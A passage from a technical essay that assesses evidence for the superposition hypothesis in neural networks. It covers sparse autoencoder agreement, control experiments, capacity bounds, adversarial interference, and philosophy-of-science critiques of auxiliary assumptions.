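With 4,096 latents, the bound guarantees fewer than 64 atoms, because the proof needs a $C$ larger than 1. The experiment found almost 3,000. The paper notes that its bound is probably loose, and its simulations recovered far more atoms than the bound guarantees. But a persistence rate of 2% would also have been compatible with the theorem.

Which latents persisted is more informative than the overall rate. In the wider dictionaries, a latent's frequency predicted well whether it would persist. When a persistent and a non-persistent latent are picked at random, the persistent one is more frequent in 80% to 92% of cases. The theory predicts this, and the GPT-2 results point the same way. But latents that are active more often also receive more training, so they might agree better across dictionaries even if no true atoms existed. The pattern also has exceptions, as Paulo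 and Belrose found a significant number of frequent latents that had no partner.

### Agreement without atoms

All these SAEs reconstruct activations as sparse sums of fixed directions. When two of them agree, both could be right, or their shared assumptions could have produced the same error in both. The cases covered so far point fairly clearly to four ways that shared assumptions can cause such errors.

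First, the training objective may favour the wrong atoms. In the example of three atoms for two features, every SAE that trained well enough would find the combination atom, whatever its seed, so the SAEs would agree perfectly. *Sparse but Wrong* proved that a limit on active latents can also favour mixed atoms. Agreement between seeds is evidence that the objective has a clear optimum, but not that the atoms at that optimum are the network's features.

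Clusters in the activations can also make dictionaries agree. In the thought experiment about a model that draws animals, dictionaries trained from different seeds would all contain the same thousand atoms, one per animal, even though the network computes with only fifty variables.

Separately trained SAEs can appear to agree completely on a circular feature even when the positions of their atoms are arbitrary. Suppose each SAE spaces $n$ atoms evenly around the circle from a random starting point. Each atom is then at most $180/n$ degrees from the nearest atom in another dictionary. With four atoms, the cosine between them is at least about 0.71, so every atom counts as a match. With twelve, it is at least about 0.97.

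Finally, SAEs may agree because they started in the same place. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the Gemma Scope SAEs used one random seed. They suspect that this explains why another study was able to match latents between neighbouring layers so well. A short calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose two atoms start from the same random direction and each keeps a cosine of 0.8 with it, the minimum that Korznikov and colleagues imposed on their soft-frozen atoms. If $c$ is the cosine between the parts that the two atoms learned, the cosine between the atoms is

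$$0.64+0.36\,c.$$

They count as a match if $c$ is just 0.17.

Agreement between dictionaries may also come from structure in the text. At a width of 131,072, the SAEs for Gemini and Nemotron had about 11,000 pairs of latents whose activity on the same texts correlated at 0.7 or higher. The pairs included latents for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and species of milkvetch. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* suggests that different models may share the same atoms. The pairs could also arise because texts about milkvetch, for example, have a lot in common, so any good embedding model places them close together and any SAE learns a latent for them. Both explanations may be partly right, but only the first concerns how the models build their representations.

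Embedding models make this harder to resolve. An embedding is the model's output, which people mostly use to compare texts. No later layer computes with it, so the experiments can't test the functional role of the atoms. The paper suggests testing its predictions next on the residual streams of language models.

### Controls

In the one comparison with a randomized network, agreement between dictionaries was much better than auto-interpretability scores at telling a trained model from an untrained one. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2 and found that the share of stable latents collapsed at a wide range of matching thresholds, even though many latents still had high auto-interpretability scores.

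The collapse is harder to interpret as evidence about sparse structure. Activations in a random transformer may themselves be sparse sums of token directions, as the calculation with embedding tables suggested. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, while these SAEs had 16,384 latents, so each run may have learned a different subset of the tokens. But the recovery principle implies that at least the most frequent tokens should have had stable atoms. Either random layers destroy the sparse structure, or SAEs can fail to agree even when it is present.

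The experiments on Gemini and Nemotron embeddings varied the seed, the sparsity and the matching rule, but none used a randomized model or data without atoms. A randomized embedding model would help separate what training created from what the text already contained. If dictionaries trained on its embeddings also kept 70% of their atoms as they grew, the persistence in the trained models would be little evidence about learning.

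Gaussian data with the same covariance as the embeddings would test the hypothesis more directly, because such data contain no features. Li has already trained SAEs on such data to measure sparsity, and the same data could be used to measure persistence. If the variance were equal in every direction, no orientation of the dictionary would be better than any other, and separate runs should rarely agree. Real embeddings vary more along some directions than others, which could draw the learned atoms towards the same directions in each run and produce some agreement without any features. Covariance would not explain the difference between that level of agreement and the observed 70%.

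A third control could use artificial data made of clusters and curves, with the same covariance as the real data. If dictionaries trained on the artificial data agreed with each other as well as those trained on the real data, agreement could not distinguish atoms from clusters and curves, however many seeds, widths and datasets the researchers compared.

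## Tests that use no learned dictionary

Even if many dictionaries agree, they may all share an error caused by the way SAEs work. Some tests avoid this risk by not training a dictionary. They still need a list of features, which most take from the model's vocabulary, an image classifier's classes, or properties that a researcher has labelled.

### Overlap between output vectors

The unembedding matrix of a language model, also called the language model head, has one row $w_i$ for each token in the vocabulary. The score for token $i$ is $w_i\cdot x$, where $x$ is the final activation. GPT-2 small has about 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions, so many of the rows must overlap. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) treats the tokens as the features and compares the overlaps with a toy model's prediction.

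Their toy model is a version of the 2022 one in which some features are more frequent than others. They also control how many features it stores, by changing how strongly training shrinks the weights. With weak superposition, the model stores roughly the $d$ most frequent features and drops the rest. If $p_i$ is the frequency of the $i$th most common feature, the loss is proportional to

$$\sum_{i>d} p_i .$$

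When $p_i$ is proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha>1$, this sum falls as $d^{-(\alpha-1)}$, so the benefit of extra width depends on the data.

With strong superposition, the model stores every feature, and the error comes from overlap. As in the 2022 model, each overlap adds a term of about $(f_i\cdot f_j)^2$ to the loss. To find the average size of this term for random directions of length one, choose the axes so that $f_j$ lies along the first. The term is then the square of the first coordinate of $f_i$. The $d$ squared coordinates of $f_i$ sum to 1, so each averages $1/d$, and the loss should fall as $1/d$ whatever the feature frequencies are. In simulations with 10,240 features and three very different frequency distributions, the fitted exponents were between 0.89 and 1.01. (The loss falls faster than $1/d$ if $\alpha$ is above about 1.5.)

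Liu and colleagues then measured the heads of four families of open models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The mean squared overlap between rows scaled to length one roughly followed $1/d$. The data were noisy, and the researchers did not fit a line to them.

This match is weak evidence about training, because random rows would produce it too. For $M$ vectors of length one, the mean squared overlap can't be lower than

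$$\frac{M-d}{d(M-1)}.$$

With 50,000 vectors in 768 dimensions, the minimum possible mean squared overlap is 0.00128, and random vectors average 0.00130. The measured overlap could therefore hardly have been lower than $1/d$, though it could have been much higher if the rows were tightly clustered. The spread of the overlaps would be more informative. In most of the toy models, overlaps between well-represented features varied less than those between random vectors, so training had arranged the features more evenly than chance would. Liu and colleagues report no such comparison for the language models.

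Liu and colleagues also infer superposition from the fact that no row has a length near zero, since the toy model gives a dropped feature a direction of length zero. But a row of zeros in a language model's head gives its token a score of 0 on every input rather than dropping it, and that score may be too high for a rare word. They themselves suggest that the usual training loss favours nonzero rows for unimportant tokens because the model has to push their scores down.

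The assumption that tokens are features matters even more. Suppose a model represented its tokens using 768 properties with perpendicular directions, such as being plural, being French or starting with a capital letter. Each row would mix many properties, so the head's 50,000 rows would overlap even though the properties were not in superposition. Counting the rows therefore establishes overcompleteness only if each token is itself a feature.

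### The fall of loss with width

The relationship between loss and width is a riskier prediction. Token frequencies follow a power law with $\alpha$ close to 1. In the toy model, weak superposition would then make the loss fall very slowly with width, with an exponent near 0, while strong superposition gives an exponent near 1. To measure the exponent $\beta$ in the language models, Liu and colleagues fitted

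$$L = \frac{C}{d^{\beta}} + L_0 ,$$

where $C$ and $\beta$ are the same for all models, and $L_0$ is a separate constant for each combination of model family and test dataset. They found $\beta = 0.91 \pm 0.04$. For the Chinchilla models, which came from an influential study of scaling, they combined two earlier relationships. Loss falls with the number of parameters with an exponent of 0.35, and the number of parameters grows as $d^{2.52}$, which gives $\beta = 0.88 \pm 0.06$.

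These exponents clearly favour the toy model with strong superposition over the one with weak superposition. They are weaker evidence for superposition itself, because other theories also predict that loss falls roughly as $1/d$. Liu and colleagues mention one in which many parameters perform the same noisy task and their errors average out. They argue that it mainly applies to models with more parameters than they need, and language models may not be like that. The wider models in these families are also deeper, so width can't explain the whole improvement. To explain an exponent near 1, Liu and colleagues have to assume that the loss due to limited depth falls at a similar rate.

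Shi and colleagues point out that the analysis does not measure the intermediate layers, where most claims about superposition apply. They suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes. Researchers could train language models of the same width and depth with different amounts of overlap and compare their losses. Liu and colleagues did something similar in the toy model, where stronger superposition lowered the loss at the same width.

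### How many features could fit

Mathematics can also establish how many features a space of a given width could hold. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, split the linearity claim in two. Linear representation is the familiar claim that $x=\sum_j a_jf_j$. Linear accessibility means that a fixed linear map can also read the strengths back. If $b_j$ is the direction used to read feature $j$, the requirement is

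$$|b_j\cdot x-a_j|\le\varepsilon$$

for every feature and every input with at most $k$ active features, whose strengths can lie anywhere between −1 and 1.

Shi and colleagues show that a width of order $k^2\log M/\varepsilon^2$ is enough for $M$ features. For small $k$, every arrangement needs a width of at least order $(k^2/\log k)\log(M/k)$. The $k^2$ comes from the worst case. If every overlap is about $1/\sqrt d$ and all $k$ active features disturb a reading in the same direction, the total disturbance is about $k/\sqrt d$. Keeping this below $\varepsilon$ requires $d\ge k^2/\varepsilon^2$. The number of features enters only through a logarithm, so for a fixed $k$, the number that can fit grows exponentially with width.

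The worst case is rare, though, because disturbances from different features usually cancel in part. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, drops the requirement that the reading work for every combination of features. For random directions and a given set of $k$ active features, and without other noise, all the readings are accurate to within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

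$$d\ge\frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2M}{\delta}.$$

For Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, the formula with $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=0.01$ allows a million features with 15 active at once, or a billion with 11 active. The number that can be active at once is therefore small and depends only weakly on the total. If 80 of the million features were active with strength 1, random overlap would give more than 3,000 inactive features readings above 0.5. A model with a million features and 80 active at once would therefore need better-arranged directions or a nonlinear way of reading them.

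Garg and colleagues describe the exponential capacity as "theoretical evidence" for the superposition hypothesis. It does remove one objection, because superposition and linear reading would have been incompatible if linear accessibility had limited the number of features to about $d$. But the theorem is about the space itself, so it applies equally to an untrained network and to one that has learned only ten features, and we can't use it to tell which networks use superposition. The proof needs suitable directions to exist, but training may produce different ones, and the data may not contain as many useful, rarely active properties as the space could represent.

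A network with room to store exponentially many features can't necessarily compute that many. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that for a broad class of tasks, including pairwise logical operations, a network with $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ features. For 4,096 neurons, that is about 1.4 million, ignoring constant factors. Shi and colleagues caution that this limit applies to an architecture that must be able to perform any task in the class, so it doesn't rule out a larger number in a particular model.

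### Adversarial examples as evidence of interference

If feature directions overlap, an attacker should be able to exploit the interference to create adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the network give a wrong answer. In the 2022 toy models, vulnerability to such changes rose with the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to extend this result to real networks. Gorton and Lewis argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) that superposition is at least one cause and may be the main one.

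The attack works by changing many features slightly, so that their small overlaps with a target feature all push its reading the same way. Suppose $M$ features have directions of length one, spread as evenly as possible over $d$ dimensions. If the attacker's changes to the features have total length $\eta$, the largest change in a linear reading is

$$\eta\sqrt{M/d}.$$

With 100 features in 20 dimensions, this is $2.2\eta$, compared with $\eta$ when every feature has its own dimension. A random change of the same length typically moves the reading by only about $0.2\eta$. The network can therefore work well on ordinary noisy inputs and still be vulnerable.

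Gorton and Lewis trained 30 toy models of this size with different levels of sparsity. Models that stored more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. They then trained new models on a mixture of normal and attacked inputs. These models were more robust and stored fewer features per dimension at the same sparsity. The feature directions are visible in the weights, so these experiments don't depend on an SAE. They are good evidence that, in toy models, superposition affects robustness and training for robustness affects superposition.

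For ResNet18, an image classifier, Gorton and Lewis had no list of features, so they used SAEs. At the same sparsity, SAEs reconstructed the activations of more robust networks better, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. They say they have no hypothesis about what else could lower the error. Robust training might concentrate the variance of the activations in fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct even if the number of features stayed the same. Gorton and Lewis standardised the activations, but that doesn't remove correlations between their entries.

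A strong attack also increased the average number of active latents in the network's last stage from 126 to 351. This fits the theory, but an SAE might respond the same way to any unusual image, so a useful control would be images with random noise of the same size as the attack's changes. Shi and colleagues also describe a study by Bereska and colleagues in which another SAE-based count of features sometimes rose after robust training. The evidence from real networks therefore has the same circularity as other SAE results.

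*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) needs no learned dictionary because it uses networks whose final weights give a direction for each class. According to a summary by Shi and colleagues, attacks on small networks with fewer dimensions than classes closely followed the direction calculated from the weights, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. This alone is weak evidence for interference, because the best attack on any linear classifier follows its weights. When the layer was widened to one dimension per class, the learned directions became perpendicular and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. This second result is more informative because the interference theory predicts it, although widening the layer changes more than the overlap.

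Adversarial examples can also arise without any superposition. A detector for one property might add up 10,000 pixel values, each with a weight of 1 or −1. Changing every pixel by 0.001 in the direction of its weight raises the output by 10. The detector has only one feature, so no other feature can interfere with it. Vulnerability alone is therefore weak evidence that a network uses superposition. Evidence that attacks weaken when features stop overlapping is much stronger, but so far it comes mostly from small networks.

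### Real activations and artificial sums

If activations are sums of features, a researcher should be able to build one by hand and have the model treat it like a real one. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues that tried this with GPT-2 small, using sentences like the earlier example about Alice and Bob. The researchers already knew which attributes of a sentence matter for this task, such as which name occurs twice. For each value of an attribute, they took the average activation over sentences with that value and subtracted the overall average $\bar x$. An artificial activation is then

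$$\hat x=\bar x+\sum_{t}(\bar x_{t}-\bar x),$$

where $t$ runs over the attribute values of one sentence and $\bar x_t$ is the average for value $t$.

The model still performed the task when the artificial activations replaced the real ones. Removing the attributes' contribution destroyed its performance, and swapping two terms in the sum had much the same effect as inserting an activation from a different sentence. The experiment could have failed if the attributes had combined in a more complicated way, so it supports linearity and functional role for this task. It can't test overcompleteness, because a handful of attributes fits easily into GPT-2's 768 dimensions. A stricter version would use combinations of attributes that never occur together in the training data. If the model had only learned a separate response to each familiar combination, we wouldn't expect it to perform the task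 with these new sums.

Artificial activations have also helped to determine what small networks compute. Shi and colleagues review a series of studies on this question. In the first, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. It had a lower loss than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, so it seemed to be computing in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues later showed that the set-up had mixed the features in the target output, and the advantage disappeared without this mixing.

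Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then used a clean target and a loss that punishes large errors more heavily. In their network, each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When they copied one feature's pattern of activity onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output switched to the other feature in every pair they tested. Unlike the lower loss in the first study, this is direct evidence that the network computed with shared neurons. But with the usual squared error, the network handled only half the features, so the result depends on the training objective.

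### What supervised probes presuppose

A linear probe needs labelled examples of a property and assumes that the property lies along a direction, but it assumes nothing about how many other features there are. Success shows only that the property is linearly readable, and a property the probe misses may still be recoverable nonlinearly. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues limited probes to a few neurons and found three that each responded to various unrelated phrases but whose summed activations picked out one compound word almost perfectly. They interpreted this as superposition, though Shi and colleagues note that Gurnee's team did not try to show that the model had more features than neurons. As in the comparison of ICA with SAEs, a test of overcompleteness would require more than $d$ properties that vary independently.

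### Which claims these tests reach

| Test | What it still assumes | Claim it can address without an SAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overlap between output vectors | Each token is a feature | Overcompleteness at the model's output |
| Fall of loss with width | Overlap is what limits the loss | Overcompleteness, indirectly |
| Capacity bounds | Linearity and sparsity | None for a particular network |
| Attacks on networks with known directions | Planted inputs or classes are the features | Overcompleteness and its effect on behaviour |
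| Artificial sums | Someone has labelled the relevant attributes | Linearity and functional role |
| Linear probes | The property has a direction and a label | Whether the property is linearly readable |

None of these tests establishes sparsity or completeness for a language model. The experimenters built sparsity into the toy models, and the capacity results assume it. Labelled attributes can be enough for one task while leaving most of the activation unexplained.

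Researchers can test for overcompleteness without a learned dictionary only where they can list the candidate features in advance, as with tokens and classes. Nobody has such a list for the middle layers of a language model, and researchers trained SAEs to compile one.

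## Auxiliary assumptions that absorb failed tests

When an SAE does badly on a language model, researchers can blame the superposition hypothesis or something about the SAE. They usually blame the SAE, and they may well be right. But if they blame it for every failure, the tests can never count against the hypothesis.

### Duhem, Quine and Lakatos

The physicist Pierre Duhem described this problem in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). Physicists derive a prediction from a hypothesis together with many other assumptions. If the prediction fails, at least one of them is false, but the experiment doesn't show which. In 1850, Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water than in air, whereas Newton and Laplace's particle theory of light predicted the opposite. Duhem thought that this refuted their theory as a whole but not the idea that light consists of particles,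 which physicists could have kept by changing other assumptions. W. V. Quine extended the point from physics to all knowledge in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), writing that any statement "can be held true come what may" if we change enough of our other beliefs.

Imre Lakatos argued in 1970 that such a change is progressive if it makes new predictions and some of them turn out to be true. A change that only removes the conflict is a sign of a degenerating research programme. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and proposed an unseen planet. They calculated where it should be, and in 1846 they found Neptune there. They later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it, and the anomaly turned out to be due to a flaw in Newton's theory.

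### Six assumptions behind a good dictionary

At least six assumptions lie between "features are sparse directions" and "this SAE will find them".

| Assumption | How it could be false | A separate test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enough latents | The model has more features than the SAE has latents | Add latents and see whether the old atoms change |
| Right sparsity | L0 differs from the number of active features | Vary L0 and measure something other than reconstruction |
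| Adequate encoder | It can't compute the right code even with the right atoms | Keep the atoms and search for the best code for each input |
| Successful optimization | A better dictionary exists, but training misses it | Start training from a better dictionary |
| Representative data | The training text rarely contains some features | Train on more text or different text |
| Valid metric | Good dictionaries can score badly | Score a dictionary that is known to be good |

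Suppose an SAE passes a test only if the hypothesis and all six assumptions are true, and each assumption has an independent 90% chance of being true. Then the SAE fails 47% of the time even if the hypothesis is true, and a failure lowers the probability of the hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.32. If each assumption instead has a 99% chance of being true, a failure lowers the probability of the hypothesis to 0.06. Testing the assumptions separately can therefore make a failure more informative.

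### Unexplained reconstruction error

SAEs leave part of a language model's activations unexplained, and the usual reason given is that they have too few latents. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, consider this almost certain, because even extremely wide SAEs seem to miss features. If they are right, wider dictionaries should have lower error, but widening a random dictionary lowers the error even on noise.

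The form of the error is more informative. If the error consists of missing features, a second SAE trained on the errors should describe them more sparsely than it describes Gaussian noise with the same covariance. Chanin and colleagues cite a finding by Engels and colleagues that some of the error may be nonlinear. This could be evidence against linearity, or it could be caused by the encoder, which is itself nonlinear. Searching for the best code for each input with the same atoms, instead of using the encoder, would help distinguish these explanations.

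### Splitting, absorption and hedging

Researchers attribute both absorption and the splitting of general latents in wide dictionaries to the pressure for sparsity. In one case of absorption, a latent for US cities fails to activate on New York and Detroit because those cities have their own latents. A separate test from the work on the atomic theory supports this explanation for absorption. Giving the smaller dictionaries more active latents removed the gap in the latent for words starting with "a".

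Chanin and colleagues describe a different problem, which they call hedging. An SAE with too few latents can lower its error by mixing a feature that has no latent into the latent of a correlated feature. Suppose a child feature occurs only together with its parent, the two are perpendicular and have strength 1, and the SAE has one latent. Let $P_1$ be the probability that the parent occurs alone and $P_{12}$ the probability that both occur. If the encoder uses the same direction as the atom, the expected error is the same as for the earlier SAE with enough latents but too low a limit on L0. The best angle $\theta$ between the atom and the parent therefore again satisfies $\tan 2\theta = 2P_{12}/P_1$. In one of their experiments, $P_1$ was 0.20 and $P_{12}$ was 0.05. The formula then gives an atom whose child component is 0.24 times its parent component, and the SAE they trained had a ratio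 of about a quarter.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Pressure for low reconstruction error |
| Worse when the dictionary is | Wider | Narrower |
| Relation between the features | One implies the other | Any correlation |
| Effect on the parent's latent | Its encoder changes, but its atom doesn't | Its encoder and atom change together |

A researcher can blame hedging when a narrow SAE does badly and absorption when a wide one does, so together the two can account for a failure at any width. Both explanations remain testable because they affect the latents differently.

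Chanin and colleagues used this difference to look for hedging in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE and trained it on another 250 million tokens. They trained a copy without the extra latents on the same text. If the old atoms had contained pieces of missing features, the new latents should have drawn those pieces out. Let $\delta_i$ be the difference between old atom $i$ in the extended SAE and in the copy. The hedging degree is

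$$h=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\lVert \mathrm{Proj}_{\text{new}}\,\delta_i\rVert-\lVert \mathrm{Proj}_{\text{random}}\,\delta_i\rVert\Big),$$

where the projections are onto the space spanned by the 64 new atoms and the space spanned by 64 random ones. It was far higher for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, and still above zero at 65,536. In a separate run with one added latent, the new latent responded to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new direction responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use to link to style sheets.

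The example is persuasive, but the overall numbers are weaker evidence. Activations vary more in some directions than in others, so changes to old atoms and newly learned atoms will both tend to lie along the high-variance directions. Random atoms don't share this tendency, so $h$ could be positive without hedging. Adding 64 latents to 128 is also a proportionally much larger change than adding 64 to 65,536, which could explain part of the trend. Adding latents to SAEs trained on Gaussian data with the same covariance would be a better control.

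The two explanations, absorption and hedging, also led to a new prediction. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but their small inner dictionaries should cause hedging, so giving those dictionaries less weight in the loss should balance the two errors. In a toy model with one parent feature and three child features, a weight of 0.25 gave nearly perfect latents. On Gemma-2-2B, an intermediate weight beat both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs on sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation.

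By Lakatos's standard this is progress, though the evidence has since weakened. Targeted probe perturbation has problems, and in a later audit Chanin found that even the most reliable version of sparse probing does poorly at distinguishing variants of one type of SAE.

### The wrong L0

*Sparse but Wrong* shows how sensitive an SAE can be to its sparsity setting. In one toy dataset, five perpendicular features were each present 40% of the time, so two were active on average. With an L0 of 2, the SAE learned all five. With an L0 of 1.8, training moved its atoms away from the correct solution, where they had started. Four of the features were correlated with the fifth, and their atoms took on some of its direction when the correlations were positive and some of the opposite direction when they were negative. If language models behave the same way, a latent for French poetry could include a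 small negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

In a larger dataset, 11 of 50 features were active on average. At an L0 of 5, an SAE had a squared error of 2.73 and a dictionary of the true features had a squared error of 4.88, so a researcher who judged dictionaries by reconstruction would have rejected the correct one.

The paper proposes finding the right L0 without labels by measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between atoms. Mixing correlated features makes atoms more alike, and in the toy data this average was lowest at the true L0. For SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the average rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Performance on more than 100 sparse probing tasks peaked near the same point. This is a progressive repair, because a measure that uses no labels predicted where performance on labelled tasks would be best.

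It supports the claim that L0 was too low in many SAEs, but not overcompleteness. These toy datasets had perpendicular features and fewer features than dimensions, so the same problem and repair occur without superposition. The L0 explanation could also become too flexible. The paper suggests that an L0 of 750 may be too high for some latents and too low for others. If both can be true of the same SAE, varying L0 can hardly ever rule out a wrong L0 as the cause of a failure.

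In the toy experiments, SAEs recovered when training lowered L0 from 20 to the correct 11, but did not fully recover when training raised it from 2 to 11. This suggests a stricter test. If the explanation holds for language models, SAEs that reach the same final L0 from above should do better at probing than those that reach it from below.

### The encoder or the dictionary

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an ordinary SAE encoder can't recover every sparse code, even when a better method could. For a ReLU encoder, suppose latent $i$ has to match the strength of feature $i$ exactly while feature $j$ is also active at varying strength. Its encoder direction $w_i$ must then be perpendicular to $f_j$, the direction of feature $j$. If feature $i$ can occur with any other feature, $w_i$ must be perpendicular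 to all the other feature directions. But in superposition, these usually span the whole space, so $w_i$ would have to be zero and latent $i$ couldn't detect feature $i$.

Iterative sparse coding avoids this limit by searching for a good code separately for each input. On synthetic data with 16 features in eight dimensions, O'Neill and colleagues found that its codes matched the true ones over 10% better than an SAE's. On GPT-2, however, sparse coding's latents were no easier to describe than the SAE's, with median scores of about 0.6 for both. An encoder with an extra hidden layer scored 0.83. The team attributes sparse coding's poor result to inadequate training, which is plausible but is another untested auxiliary assumption.

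*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested the encoder more directly by withholding certain combinations of features from training. For instance, an SAE might see feature 1 with feature 2, and feature 2 with feature 3, but never 1 with 3. Classifiers that used the SAE's codes then did badly on the withheld combinations. The paper's introduction attributes such failures to the encoder and says they are "not an indictment of the superposition hypothesis".

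They concluded from their own experiments that the SAE's dictionary was the main problem. When they kept that dictionary and replaced the encoder with an iterative search, recovery hardly improved. When they gave the search the true dictionary, accuracy on new combinations of features was about 0.97, even with 10,000 features. More training data didn't solve the problem for SAEs. It did for a classical dictionary-learning method with 100 features, but that method also failed with thousands.

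The experiment properly tested an auxiliary assumption by changing one part and keeping the rest fixed. It could have confirmed that the encoder caused the failure, and did not. Optimization is the next possible cause. But the result with the true atoms shows that sparse coding works on data built from such atoms, not that language models contain them.

On Gemma-2-2B, the classical method averaged 95.8% accuracy on eight classification tasks, compared with 95.6% for a probe on the raw activations and 94.6% for a TopK SAE. The gain over the probe is only 0.2 percentage points, and none of these tasks tests new combinations of features. A dataset of text with known combinations withheld from training would test the theory much better. Barin-Pacela and colleagues expect linear probes to fail on such data, so if the probes succeeded, that could count against heavy superposition.

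### Weak results against simple methods

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE latents with raw activations on 113 classification tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines, mainly using Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they trained a classifier on the latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and compared it with five standard methods that used the raw activations.

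The study used validation data to choose a method for each task, which avoided picking the best one in hindsight. It then measured whether adding SAE classifiers to the options improved the test results. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure selected an SAE for 14 tasks, and the overall results were slightly worse. Adding SAEs didn't help on average when training data were scarce or unbalanced either. In direct comparisons, SAE classifiers also did worse than ordinary logistic regression when some labels were wrong and when the test data differed from the training data.

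Other teams have since offered explanations for SAEs' weak results. *Feature Hedging* suggests that SAEs have too few latents, *Sparse but Wrong* that their L0 is too low, and *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that they learn bad dictionaries. Each could explain the weak results, so we can't determine from those results alone which is right.

Kantamneni and colleagues' data partly test the L0 and hedging explanations. Higher L0 improved the SAE classifiers, as the L0 explanation predicts. But the classifiers that lost already used the highest L0 available at each width, so low L0 isn't a complete explanation unless the right value is higher still. Increasing the width from 16,000 to a million latents made little difference, which is evidence against hedging as the main cause. However, wider dictionaries also have more absorption, which could have cancelled the benefit of reduced hedging. Testing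 this would require measuring hedging and absorption separately.

The superposition hypothesis never clearly predicted that SAEs would improve classifiers. If a property has its own direction, a classifier with enough labels can find that direction without an SAE. An SAE should help most when labels are scarce, so its failure to help there is more surprising, but this is still mainly evidence about SAEs rather than about the hypothesis.

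Newer SAEs haven't changed the results much. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports a design that beat the available SAE baselines on SAEBench's probing tasks but improved only marginally on the 113 tasks. Some studies of text classification report good results for SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* argues that these results need not contradict the negative ones, because the studies differ in their representations, latent selection, classifiers and baselines. This argument is reasonable, but it makes it harder to say which result would count against SAEs.

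SAEs also did badly at steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *AxBench* that prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and that SAEs were not competitive. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) describe their reply, *Steering LLMs?*, as a partial rebuttal. They report that SAEs can perform comparably to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, when the latents are properly selected and labelled.

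According to this reply, steering worked poorly because the latents were poorly chosen, and better steering after a better choice is direct evidence for that explanation. The improvement supports the view that the chosen latents play a functional role, but it doesn't test overcompleteness, since steering needs only one useful direction at a time. It also doesn't address the results of Kantamneni and colleagues, who studied classification.

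### Geometry without an explanation

The superposition hypothesis explains why feature directions overlap, but not why related features lie close together or why the days of the week lie in order on a circle. If overlap were only a side effect of crowding, a random arrangement would be enough.

One reply is that the arrangement of feature directions reflects which features occur together. But the correlations between all pairs of features contain almost as much information as the directions, so a theory that takes those correlations as given leaves most of the geometry unexplained. The reply also conflicts with the toy models of 2022. In those models, features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions, but the directions for "Wednesday" and "Thursday" are next to each other even though the two rarely describe the same day.

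A more promising repair is to say that confusing Wednesday with Thursday harms the model's performance less than confusing Wednesday with Paris. This leads to a new prediction that researchers could test. They could estimate the harm from each confusion by swapping features and measuring how much the model's output worsens. If those estimates predicted the angles between other features, the repair would be progressive.

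### When synthetic data support a repair

In many of these repairs, a researcher builds data on which the hypothesis is true, shows that a standard SAE fails on it, and changes the SAE until it succeeds. This shows that the suspected fault can cause the failure and that the repair can fix it.

Like the low recovery rates on synthetic data, the same experiment also makes the original failure on the language model weaker evidence against the hypothesis, because a standard SAE fails even when the hypothesis is true.

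If a repaired SAE worked reliably on realistic synthetic data but still failed on the language model, that failure would be much stronger evidence against the superposition hypothesis than the first one was. The repairs described here aren't yet that reliable. Balancing a Matryoshka SAE worked in a toy model with four features, and correcting L0 worked with 50, but recovery is still poor on the larger synthetic benchmarks.

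### Redefining "feature"

Even with a perfect SAE, researchers could still absorb a failed test by changing what counts as a feature. Smith's 2024 essay on the strong feature hypothesis addresses this more directly than most technical papers do. He criticizes the idea that a large enough list of interpretable directions would describe everything a network computes.

Smith's main objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system can behave as if it knows something without storing that knowledge in any particular place. If a chess program ranks one move above another after searching 200 moves ahead, the final ranking may appear in one variable, but the reasons for it may exist only in the search as a whole. Explaining behavior by features also leads to a regress. If a network recognizes Arabic by activating an Arabic feature, one still has to explain how it computes that feature,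 and eventually the explanation has to be a process that doesn't rely on a further feature. Smith later wrote that this objection was probably always fatal to versions of the hypothesis in which every feature has a meaning people can understand.

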